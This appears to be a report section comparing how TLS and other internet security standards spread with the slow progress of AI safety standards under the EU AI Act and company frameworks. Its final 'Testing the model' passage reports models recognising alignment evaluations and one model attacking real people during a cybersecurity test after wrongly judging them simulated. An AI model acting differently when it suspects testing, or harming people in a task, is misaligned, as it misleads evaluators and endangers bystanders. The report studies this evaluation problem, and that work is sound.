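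Sudden changes at individual hosting companies are better evidence of what sped up adoption. Holz and colleagues found no TLS 1.3 on sites hosted by the website builder Squarespace before February 2019, and by March nearly 90% had it. At another host, SingleHop, support rose from about 15% to nearly 85% in four months. Customers of other hosts had the same standard and browsers available but saw no such jump. Thousands of site owners are unlikely to have acted independently at about the same time, so the hosts' decisions almost certainly caused these changes.

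Firefox records what caused each page load to switch from HTTP to HTTPS, which provides similar evidence about users. In early 2025, 90.4% of page loads needed no switch, and various mechanisms upgraded another 1.7%, or more than 1.4 billion page loads in a month. An automatic mode that tries HTTPS first and falls back if it fails accounted for 30.4% of these upgrades, although Firefox had so far turned it on by default only in some situations. A stricter mode that users must turn on accounted for 2.3%. Only about two million people had ever chosen it, and a third of them later turned it off.

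### The price of relying on a few large firms

Holz and colleagues attribute the fast adoption of TLS 1.3 to concentration among web providers. They do not measure the drawbacks of that concentration and ask other researchers to study them more closely, but some are visible in the figures.

When a large hosting company is slow to adopt a new protocol, all its customers are delayed too. In May 2019, GoDaddy hosted 15.2% of encrypted .com, .net and .org domains, more than any other company Holz and colleagues examined. Practically none of those domains supported TLS 1.3, and their owners may never have known there was a decision to make.

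Certificate issuance is even more concentrated. Let's Encrypt and Google together issued about 77% of the certificates in Helme's survey. If either had to stop issuing for several weeks, browsers would begin to show warnings for sites whose certificates had expired, and shorter certificate lifetimes leave less time to recover. Automation makes it easier for site owners to switch to another authority, but only if they have prepared to do so.

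Google helps decide which certificates browsers accept and also runs the second-largest certificate authority in the survey, so its rules can hurt its competitors. The rules can also be good, and none of these studies reports that Google has abused its position, but website owners have no vote on the rules and little choice about complying.

Relying on companies like Cloudflare also weakens confidentiality. Such a company speeds up and protects a site by standing between it and its visitors, which requires decrypting the traffic. Mirian and colleagues cite earlier work showing that popular sites routinely share their private keys with these companies. The visitor's connection is safe from eavesdroppers on the network, but a company the visitor may never have heard of can read everything that passes through.

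## Is TLS typical of security standards?

TLS spread faster than several other internet upgrades of its era. The slower upgrades gave organisations little benefit until thousands of them had acted, whereas one browser and one website can start using a new version of TLS by themselves. TLS is a poorer guide to standards that require someone to test a product or inspect an organisation, which are closer to AI safety standards and have a worse record.

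The table compares TLS 1.2 with six other changes. Most rows show the time from a specification's publication until it accounted for about half of real use. The exceptions are DNSSEC, which is far below half, and Wi-Fi, whose row shows the time between the first security design and the latest.

| Change | Start | Stage reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP on the ARPANET | September 1981 | Whole network, January 1983 | 1 year 4 months |
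| Post-quantum key exchange | August 2024 | 52% of human web traffic at Cloudflare, December 2025 | 1 year 4 months |
| TLS 1.2 | August 2008 | Half of connections in a mostly North American sample, 2014 | About 6 years |
| Signed internet routing (RPKI) | 2012 | About half covered, by 2026 | Up to 14 years |
| IPv6 | 1998 | 50% of Google's users, March 2026 | Over 27 years |
| Signed domain names (DNSSEC) | 2005 | Under 10%, 2026 | About 21 years so far |
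| Wi-Fi security | 1997 (WEP) | WPA3, 2018 | 21 years |

### Upgrades that depend on other people

IPv6 has little to do with security, so it helps show whether security standards are unusually slow. It replaces IPv4, the older internet addressing system, which has too few addresses for all the devices now online. A computer with only an IPv6 address cannot connect directly to one with only an IPv4 address. Early adopters therefore had to pay for IPv6 while still running IPv4, and Bucknall and colleagues attribute IPv6's slow spread to this.

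Ford (2026) reports that the share of Google's users on IPv6 passed half for the first time on 28 March 2026, reaching 50.10%. Other measurements are lower. The regional address registry APNIC puts worldwide use at 43%, according to Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services matching IPv4* (2026). Belson (2025), in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, found that IPv6 carried less than a third of requests where both IPv4 and IPv6 were available, but over two-thirds in India. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) points out that adoption is very uneven, which a single worldwide line does not show.

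DNSSEC protects the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. The original directory gave no proof that an answer was genuine. With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain signs its entries, and the service that looks up the address checks the signature. Neither step is useful without the other. Bucknall and colleagues put adoption in single digits and partly blame this collective-action problem. DNSSEC can also do harm, because a domain whose signatures expire becomes unreachable for everyone whose lookup service checks them. The owner of an encrypted website also has less to gain from DNSSEC, since the site's TLS certificate already exposes most impostors.

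RPKI deals with a similar weakness in routing. Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, and for decades they accepted these announcements without checking them. RPKI lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed statement of which network may announce it. It has done better than DNSSEC, perhaps because one large network that rejects false announcements protects all the customers behind it. Bucknall and colleagues report that coverage reached 50% only recently, and Belson reports that it kept improving during 2025. Coverage counts the signed statements but does not show how many networks act on them.

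The fastest change in the table happened on the ARPANET, a research network that was the internet's forerunner and had a single owner, the US Defense Department. Its managers permanently disabled its original protocol on 1 January 1983, sixteen months after the publication of TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries internet traffic. This forced everyone on the network to switch by that date, and nobody since has had the power to impose such a change on the internet.

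The history of Wi-Fi looks more like that of TLS. WEP, the encryption in the original 1997 standard, relied on RC4, the cipher that later caused serious problems in TLS. In 2001 researchers showed how to recover a network's key. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade group that certifies devices, released WPA in 2003 as a stopgap that much existing equipment could run after a software update. WPA2 followed in 2004 with a modern cipher. The next version, WPA3, came fourteen years later, in 2018, months after Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2's handshake. Other researchers had already proved that handshake secure. As with the weaknesses found in TLS 1.3, the attack did not contradict the proof, which had not covered the moment when a device installs its key.

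### The move to post-quantum encryption

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an open competition to find cryptography that quantum computers could not break. It published the first standards in August 2024. Eight years is nearly twice as long as the IETF took to write TLS 1.3, and NIST used much of the time to let cryptographers attack the candidates. SIKE, a key exchange still under consideration, had been under public scrutiny for more than four years when two cryptographers broke it in 2022 with an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core.

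Adoption was much quicker. In June 2026, Helme found that 44% of the popular sites that responded (358,115 of 819,002) chose a hybrid of NIST's ML-KEM and an older key exchange. The share was 55% among sites where the survey recorded a key exchange. Belson found that the post-quantum share of human web traffic at Cloudflare rose from 29% to 52% during 2025.

Less than five months after NIST published its standards, the share was already 29%, because browsers and websites had started with a draft version. As with TLS 1.3, counting from publication leaves out some of the rollout.

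Most site owners did nothing to cause the rise, which Helme attributes to Cloudflare and Google turning the hybrid on by default. Apple added to it in September 2025 by releasing iOS 26, which offers hybrid key exchange automatically. Within four days, according to Belson, the post-quantum share of requests from Apple's mobile devices rose from just under 2% to 11%, and by early December it was above 25%. In Kuwait, where about half of all requests come from these devices, the national share went from 13% to 37% over the year. Turning the hybrid on by default was safe because if either side doesn't support it, the two computers use an older key exchange and the page still loads.

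Signatures have hardly begun to change. All of the about 646,500 certificate keys in Helme's count were of a type that a large quantum computer could break. One reason for the lag is that encryption was more urgent. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, so each year of delay exposes another year of secrets. Forging a signature doesn't help an attacker read old traffic, so the attacker would need the quantum computer at the time of the connection.

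New signatures also need more people to cooperate. A browser and a server can agree on a new key exchange between themselves, but for a new kind of certificate, certificate authorities must issue it and browser makers must trust the authorities' new keys. Size is another problem, because a handshake usually carries several signatures. The smallest signature in NIST's main signature standard is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the elliptic-curve signatures common today.

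The last big change of signature type was slow even without those difficulties. TLS has supported elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA) since 2006, yet in June 2022 sites with the older RSA keys still outnumbered sites with ECDSA keys by more than two to one. ECDSA was more common by June 2026, largely because of what the certificate authorities chose to issue. In Helme's survey, it accounts for 92% of the certificates from Google's authority but 6% of those from Amazon's. If the change to post-quantum signatures takes even roughly as long, starting it once a quantum computer works would be far too late. Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting a common type of authority key in March 2027, in an attempt to start early.

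### Testing products against a standard

The US government tried having experts examine operating systems to find out whether the systems were secure. In August 1983 the Defense Department published the Orange Book, which set out criteria for these examinations. Lipner, who reviewed the text before publication and later ran security programmes at Microsoft, tells its history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

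The Orange Book sorted products into classes. C2 roughly described a good commercial system, with access controls for each user and a log of what people did. The B classes added labels that kept secret information from users without clearance. A1, the top class, required a formally verified design. The planners expected manufacturers to start at C2 and work up.

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had completed evaluation at B2 or higher, and that year Digital Equipment cancelled its own high-security system for lack of customers. Businesses did not want controls designed for military secrets, and the government was too small a customer to change what manufacturers built. Government policy since 1987 had been that agencies handling national security information should use systems at the lower C2 level. Lipner's yearly totals add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, several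 of them repeat evaluations of the same product.

The criteria were also hard to apply. The people who wrote them had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people did the evaluating. An early draft had named IBM's RACF as an example of a C2 product, but evaluators rated it C1 in 1984, apparently because it could not guarantee that a new file would contain nothing left over from a deleted one. Manufacturers and evaluators later posted more than 2,500 messages in an online forum about what the Orange Book meant. Evaluators demanded more design documents than the text seemed to require, and companies hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use.

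*Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020) says that an evaluation could take two or three years, so approved products were always obsolete. *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (Schneier, 2001) blames the cost of testing, the small number of laboratories, and ratings that meant little to civilian buyers.

Other countries had set up their own schemes, and manufacturers were paying for two evaluations of the same product. The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the separate schemes. AFCEA's *Security Product Trust Demands Laboratory Test and Evaluation* dates version 2.0 to May 1998, two years after the first version. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations under the standard and nine more accepted the results.

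That solved the duplication, but manufacturers still chose and paid the laboratory, a weakness of the European scheme. According to Anderson, they shopped around for the easiest one. A laboratory could lose its licence for lax evaluations under the European scheme, but none ever did. Established firms could also write requirements that mainly raised their competitors' costs. A start-up selling specialised security hardware might need several years and several million euros to get through the process.

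The Common Criteria were also poorly suited to software. An evaluation covers one version of a product, and most products now receive security patches every month. From the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding many flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better than others. In 2014, just over thirty years after the Orange Book was published, the US scheme decided that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and it moved to narrow tests of particular features.

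Lipner thinks the harm outweighed the good but gives the Orange Book some credit. Most major manufacturers sought C2 ratings, and the features C2 required are now common, though manufacturers might have added them anyway. Anderson, a much harsher critic, concedes that the Common Criteria had some success with products such as smartcards, where other rules require companies to get a certificate. His account of the laboratories is based more on long experience in the field than on measurement, so it is better evidence of how the scheme could go wrong than of how often it did.

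### Inspecting organisations

Other regimes set security rules for whole organisations. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared US examples in electricity, nuclear power, chemicals, health care, card payments and government contracting. They conclude that such a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, independent checks and penalties. Most of the cases they describe lacked at least one of these for years:

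- **Electricity.** After a huge blackout in 1965, the industry set up voluntary reliability rules, which some companies did not fully follow. Congress made such rules enforceable in 2005, forty years after the blackout that prompted them and two years after an even bigger one.
- **Health records.** The law dates from 1996, and for years regulators mostly let organisations assess themselves. Audits in 2016 and 2017 found widespread failures. The rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point 60 investigators enforced them.
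- **Defence contractors.** Companies vouched for their own security until audits in 2019 found that many lacked basic protections. A rule issued in 2024 requires many of them to undergo an outside assessment.
- **Chemical plants.** The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. Its legal authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023.

The health and defence cases are strong evidence against relying on self-assessment, because in both someone eventually checked. Outside checks can fail too. In the card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security problems received certificates.

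None of this shows which regime made organisations safest, and Mitch and colleagues could not tell because too little data on security performance is public. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that measurements of what works are very hard to find across the whole field. Anyone can scan a million websites and count the TLS versions they use, but there is no similar way to check whether clinics protect their patients' records.

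Microsoft also asked experts in eight fields what AI developers and evaluators could learn from their experience of testing. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the lawyer Stewart Baker, who wrote the cybersecurity study, says that setting standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing to an answer anyone has found, but has been "at best a partial success". He links the failures to politics and policy. The history of the Orange Book supports this view, since much of what went wrong concerned who bought the products, who paid for the tests and which country's companies could take part.

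According to Microsoft's summary of the same title (2025), Baker also warns that early design choices reflect their time and are hard to undo later. The Orange Book's higher classes grew out of the Air Force's problem, around 1970, of letting people with different security clearances share one computer. Twenty years later, evaluators were still testing systems against that problem, although most customers were worried about something else.

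Testing before release has worked better in some other fields. Microsoft lists civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals as fields where such testing gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. Regulators in those fields have had decades to build detailed standards, often after well-documented disasters. Even there, the quality of the testing depends on who does it. Anderson describes how the US aviation regulator let Boeing's engineers take over much of its certification work before the two 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people.

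### Why some changes were fast

The quick changes either kept everyone connected or had someone with the authority to cut people off. Post-quantum key exchange falls back to an older method, and TLS 1.3 falls back to TLS 1.2. The ARPANET had no fallback after January 1983, but its managers could order everyone to switch. IPv6 had neither advantage, since early adopters had to run two systems side by side and no authority could turn the old one off.

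It also helped if the first people to adopt a change benefited immediately. Hybrid key exchange protects traffic between any browser and website that both support it, even if nobody else does. Owners who signed their domains in 2005, by contrast, had to wait for lookup services to start checking signatures before they benefited.

Large companies speed up adoption only where they control enough of the system. Google and Cloudflare both offer IPv6, but they can't make an internet provider upgrade its network or a household replace an old router. For key exchange, their own default settings and Apple's were enough to speed up adoption.

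The testing regimes had few of these advantages. Manufacturers paid for evaluations long before they knew whether customers would care about the results. A default setting also can't carry out an audit. Software can automate parts of one, as the card industry's scanners do, but a person still has to judge whether the scanners check for the right things.

### Standards that never caught on

TLS is famous because it succeeded, so it is a biased sample. In the 1980s, the main rival to TCP/IP was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols designed by international standards bodies and backed by the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and Digital Equipment. Its committees aimed to complete the specifications before anyone had built working software, and the need to satisfy every party made those specifications very complicated. Bucknall and colleagues recount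 that by the early 1990s, many of the committees were organising their work by email over TCP/IP, the system they were trying to replace. OSI then died out as a working network, but one piece that survived is X.509, the format of the certificates that TLS uses.

Such failures have no adoption time to count, and leaving them out makes adoption look faster than it is. Five of the changes in the table at the start of this section reached about half of their intended use, and the median time was about six years, for TLS 1.2. Adding DNSSEC, which hasn't reached that level after about 21 years, and OSI, which never will, moves the median to RPKI, at up to fourteen years. The direction of the error is clear, even though seven hand-picked cases can't give a reliable average and TLS 1.3 spread faster than TLS 1.2.

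For retirement times the bias is in the opposite direction, and TLS makes standards look slower to retire than they typically are. TLS 1.0 took 22 years to retire because so many people depended on it. OSI was easy to drop because it had few users to move. The retirement times of TLS are therefore a guide to what happens after a standard becomes widespread, which most proposed standards never do.

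## How far have AI safety standards got?

Most AI safety standards are still drafts. The finished ones mainly cover how a company should manage risk, and the company still decides how much risk to accept. The European Union has gone furthest in tying standards to law. It asked for a full set by April 2025, but only one had legal effect by October 2026, and the EU has postponed the rules the set was meant to support.

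The table lists the main documents that had a deadline.

| Document | Start | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks promised by 16 AI companies | May 2024 | February 2025 | Some companies missed the date |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | September 2024 | May 2025 | Published July 2025 |
| EU standard on quality management | May 2023 | April 2025, then August 2025, then late 2026 | In legal effect since October 2026 |
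| EU standard on risk management | May 2023 | The same three dates | Draft |
| EU standard on cybersecurity | May 2023 | The same three dates | Draft |
| Global framework for AI risks | November 2026 | November 2027 | Requested by the UN Secretary-General |

### Company frameworks and government declarations

AI companies wrote the first safety frameworks themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both list dangerous abilities that a model might gain, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describe what the company will do if a model gets close to having them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, but some missed that deadline. Companies can change their frameworks at any time, and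 several have done so.

US states have begun to require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. California's law makes it harder for a company to drop its framework quietly, but the company still chooses most of the content, including the level of risk at which it would withhold a model.

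The US federal government has relied on voluntary guidance. NIST, the agency that ran the post-quantum competition, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and sets no pass mark. In 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, started the AI Agent Standards Initiative, a programme to develop standards for AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

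The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, includes rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. A code of practice shows developers how to comply. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The code came out on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the rules took effect. It was ten weeks past the date set in the Act, a short delay for this field.

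Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. That may be enough time to agree on principles, but probably not on a technical standard. TLS 1.0 took more than two years, even though it was based on a working protocol.

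### How late are the European standards?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples include AI used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The Act describes these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that a company may ignore the standards and interpret the law for itself. Following a harmonised standard (one the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal) is safer, because regulators then presume that the company's system meets the parts of the law that the standard covers.

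The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023. Their first deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They missed it, and in June 2025 the Commission revised its request and gave them until August, which they also missed. They then set a target of the last quarter of 2026.

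The first standard completed was EN 18286, on quality management, which covers the policies, records and checks a company uses to control how it builds and maintains its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026. The project's public record, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 2 December as the due date for approval, so approval came almost six months ahead of the latest schedule. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was about eighteen months after the original deadline.

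The risk management standard is further behind. *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of work to 9 April 2024, eleven months after the Commission's request and only a year before the deadline. The draft was ready for public comment in May 2026, and DIN accepted comments on the German edition until 11 November. The cybersecurity draft was also delayed. It should have gone out for comment by 27 August 2025, but CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that it went out more than eight months late, on 7 May 2026.

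The EU moved its legal deadlines partly because of these delays. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and a year later to AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble cites the late standards and other guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

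The new dates are fixed. If the remaining standards are late again, the rules will apply without them unless the EU passes another law.

The standards are late as much because of the deadlines as because of the work. The Commission allowed less than two years, but the average European standard takes six, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission now wants to cut that average to four. EN 18286 took three years and one month from request to approval, which is about half the average and less time than the IETF spent on TLS 1.3. Given how long standards usually take, it was predictable that the high-risk rules would be due before the standards were ready.

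### What did CEN and CENELEC do to catch up?

By autumn 2025 the two bodies were trying to save time. On 30 September they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two more measures from mid-October. The bodies asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft could skip the final vote if national members voted for it at the public comment stage.

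When a draft skips the final vote under the second measure, the committee publishes it and deals with the comments in the next version. An IETF working group, by contrast, has to answer each technical objection before it publishes. A reviewer of a European draft could therefore point out a real flaw and see it published anyway, in a document that regulators may then have to treat as evidence of compliance. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and say they will begin the next version immediately.

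The committee doing the work, JTC 21, has also faced complaints about openness. It dates from 2021 and includes industry, small firms, academics and campaign groups, which CEN-CENELEC calls the widest participation ever in European AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

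These two pressures conflict. Opening the committee to more people usually means more comments to answer, and a small drafting group is quick because it leaves most people out.

### Standards for processes and standards for behaviour

A process standard sets out what an organisation must do, such as appoint someone to be responsible for risk, keep records, or review its systems every year. A behaviour standard concerns the AI system itself, for example how often it may give a wrong answer in a specified test. A company can follow a process standard and still release a dangerous system if it records the danger and decides to accept it.

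The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is a process standard that describes a management system for organisations that build or use AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in 2023. Two years later they published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that audit and certify such systems.

Work on measuring AI systems is less advanced. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards service, reports that as of July 2026 the ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more. The unfinished ones included a series on testing AI systems and a standard on evaluating the accuracy of software that processes language. JTC 21 had finished a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists but was still working on one for evaluating the accuracy of software that interprets images.

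The division isn't perfect. ISO and IEC have already published standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the subjects it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover. But a standard way to measure accuracy doesn't determine what score is good enough.

One practical reason process standards came first is that a committee can write them before anyone knows how to measure the safety of each kind of system. No single test would be useful for both a hiring tool and a medical scanner, but the makers of both can keep records and review complaints. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that the quality standard is not specific to any sector.

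The same CEN and CENELEC announcement says that EN 18286 "changes everything". More specifically, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that the standard turns legal requirements into processes that somebody can verify, and that this gives consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe AI. The claim about processes is plausible, but the claim about safeguards needs evidence that companies with good processes build safer systems. The US government's Orange Book evaluations are a reason for doubt, because some manufacturers produced documents only for the evaluators.

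### Would two auditors reach the same verdict?

One way to judge a requirement is to ask whether two competent auditors, checking the same company separately, would reach the same conclusion. For the IETF's ban on TLS 1.0 they almost always would, because each can connect to the server, offer only TLS 1.0, and see whether the server refuses the connection.

The European draft on risk management is harder to apply. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires companies to set "objective criteria" for which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applications. One allows its software to wrongly reject one qualified applicant in a thousand, and the other allows one in twenty. Both document their limit, and tests show their software stays within it. Two auditors could easily agree that each company had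 followed its own criteria, and they could pass software from the second company that the first would have had to reject.

The draft gives an auditor some grounds to object. Companies must consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and an annex covers the evidence behind their criteria, so an auditor could argue that one in twenty is far worse than competing products achieve. Whether a second auditor would make the same objection depends on how well both know the market and whether anyone has published comparable figures.

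ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also lets manufacturers set the acceptable levels of risk, but regulators have decades of experience with similar devices. There may be nothing comparable for a new kind of AI system.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI has a different problem, because some of its terms are vague. Its Commitment 8 deals with who is responsible for managing the most serious risks, and it has three parts:

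- **Measure 8.1** tells developers to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.
- **Measure 8.2** tells them to give the people responsible appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power.
- **Measure 8.3** tells them to promote a healthy risk culture.

Auditors would probably agree on whether a company has named someone for each of the four responsibilities. They could disagree about whether a safety team of ten is "appropriate", and it is hard to see what would settle a dispute over whether a company's culture is healthy.

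More than fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this one commitment. It applies the methods that lawyers use to interpret legislation and ends with practical recommendations. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, although that is the most concrete of the commitment's three measures. Its detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 should make verdicts more consistent, but the need for such a checklist recalls the long arguments over what the Orange Book meant.

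The draft on cybersecurity comes closer to something an auditor could test. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the draft, lists attacks that a high-risk system should resist, such as tampering with its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause mistakes. An auditor can try some of these attacks and check whether the system resists them. But the draft requires technical measures "where appropriate", so two auditors might still disagree about which attacks a given system has to withstand.

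### Are the standards too late or too early?

People who think standards are coming too late point to how fast organisations are adopting AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) argues that the gap between adoption and readiness to secure these systems keeps widening. Its priorities, based on consultation with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, include technical standards with measurable baselines. Methods for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias, but their affiliation is still a reason to be careful with the ranking.

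The European postponement strengthens this side's argument, because late rules exempt more systems. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply may keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The postponement therefore gives companies up to sixteen more months to release exempt systems. Some could stay in use for years, as TLS 1.0 did on old servers. Many AI products change often and may soon lose the exemption, but a system that nobody updates would keep it.

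Others see the delay as useful. Bartoletti (2026), in *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance*, argues that companies should use the time to set up controls that will outlast any particular deadline. Despite the delay, authorities began to enforce other parts of the Act, including new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

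Raposo (2026) is more critical in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU gave itself more time without fixing this. If she is right, better standards will help only a little, because they can explain a legal duty but not remove it.

The opposite worry is that early standards will lock in bad practices. Stewart Baker's warning about early design choices applies here, and the hurried design of SSL 2 is an example. A company that has trained staff, bought software and paid auditors to meet one standard will resist changing to another, even if the first turns out to measure the wrong things.

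The Commission seems to share this concern about general-purpose models. By October 2026 it had not requested any standards for them. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the code of practice first. This is a sensible way to find out which requirements work, but developers who follow the code get less legal certainty, because only those who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to have complied.

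Supporters of early standards can reply that waiting also entrenches practices, because without a common standard each company develops its own habits and whatever the largest ones do becomes normal. They can add that a management standard should be easier to replace than SSL 2 was. When a company adopts a new edition of a quality standard, it has to rewrite documents and retrain people, but its customers' software keeps working.

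That reply is convincing for process standards. An early one may waste effort, but a committee can correct it in the next edition. The reply is weaker for standards that set a pass mark. If a standard counts a system as safe because it passed a test, and the test later proves too easy, customers will already have relied on the result. The stakes are highest for the most capable models, and nobody has yet agreed on a test for them.

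The Commission's October 2026 proposal on standard-setting would let companies use a standards committee's interim results to support a claim that they comply with the law, the Brussels Times reports. This is a possible compromise, because companies would have something to work from sooner and the committee could still make changes before publishing a final text.

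## Can anyone check that an AI developer follows a standard?

Outsiders can check whether an AI developer has published a safety framework, run the tests it promised and made somebody responsible for risk, although most of these checks depend on the company giving them access. Nobody can yet confirm that a model will behave as safely in use as it did in tests, or that a rival country's data centres are keeping to an agreed limit on training.

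### What made TLS checkable?

Anyone can scan a public server without permission and at almost no cost, and a second person who repeats the scan should get the same result. A browser can then refuse to connect based on that result.

A scan can check only narrow points, such as whether a server still accepts a banned protocol version, and can't show how carefully an operator guards its private key.

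AI has only partial equivalents of the scans and browser checks used for security protocols. Anyone with an account can question a released model, which is a little like scanning a server, but this reveals nothing about the models a company uses only internally, or about its records and security. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. A regulator can penalise a developer if the law allows it, and customers can leave, but both have to wait for somebody else's findings, whereas a browser checks each connection itself as it happens.

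### Testing the model

In an outside evaluation, people who don't work for the developer give a model tasks and record what it can do and how it behaves. The nonprofit METR, which does much of this work, published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

If a model breaks into a practice computer system during a test, it clearly has the ability to do so. Failing the test is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions, more time or extra tools. An evaluator can therefore confirm that a company tested for a dangerous ability, but will find it much harder to confirm that the model lacks it.

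Behaviour is harder still to test, because a model may recognise the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. A web server does not recognise tests in this way. Its operator could in theory program it to treat scanners differently from browsers, but would have little reason to.

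The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, because a model can mention that it may be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a measure that comes closer to showing this. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

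cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. That is a serious omission, because the direction matters. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the results make it look safer than it is. If it takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real, they make it look worse.

There is some evidence of the second effect, though it isn't reassuring. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in many situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things.

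Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe the scenario isn't real. Good behaviour deserves less confidence until we know how awareness of testing affects a model's behaviour. A standard can therefore reasonably use tests to reject a model, but a pass shows only that the evaluators found no problem.

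### Investigating what went wrong

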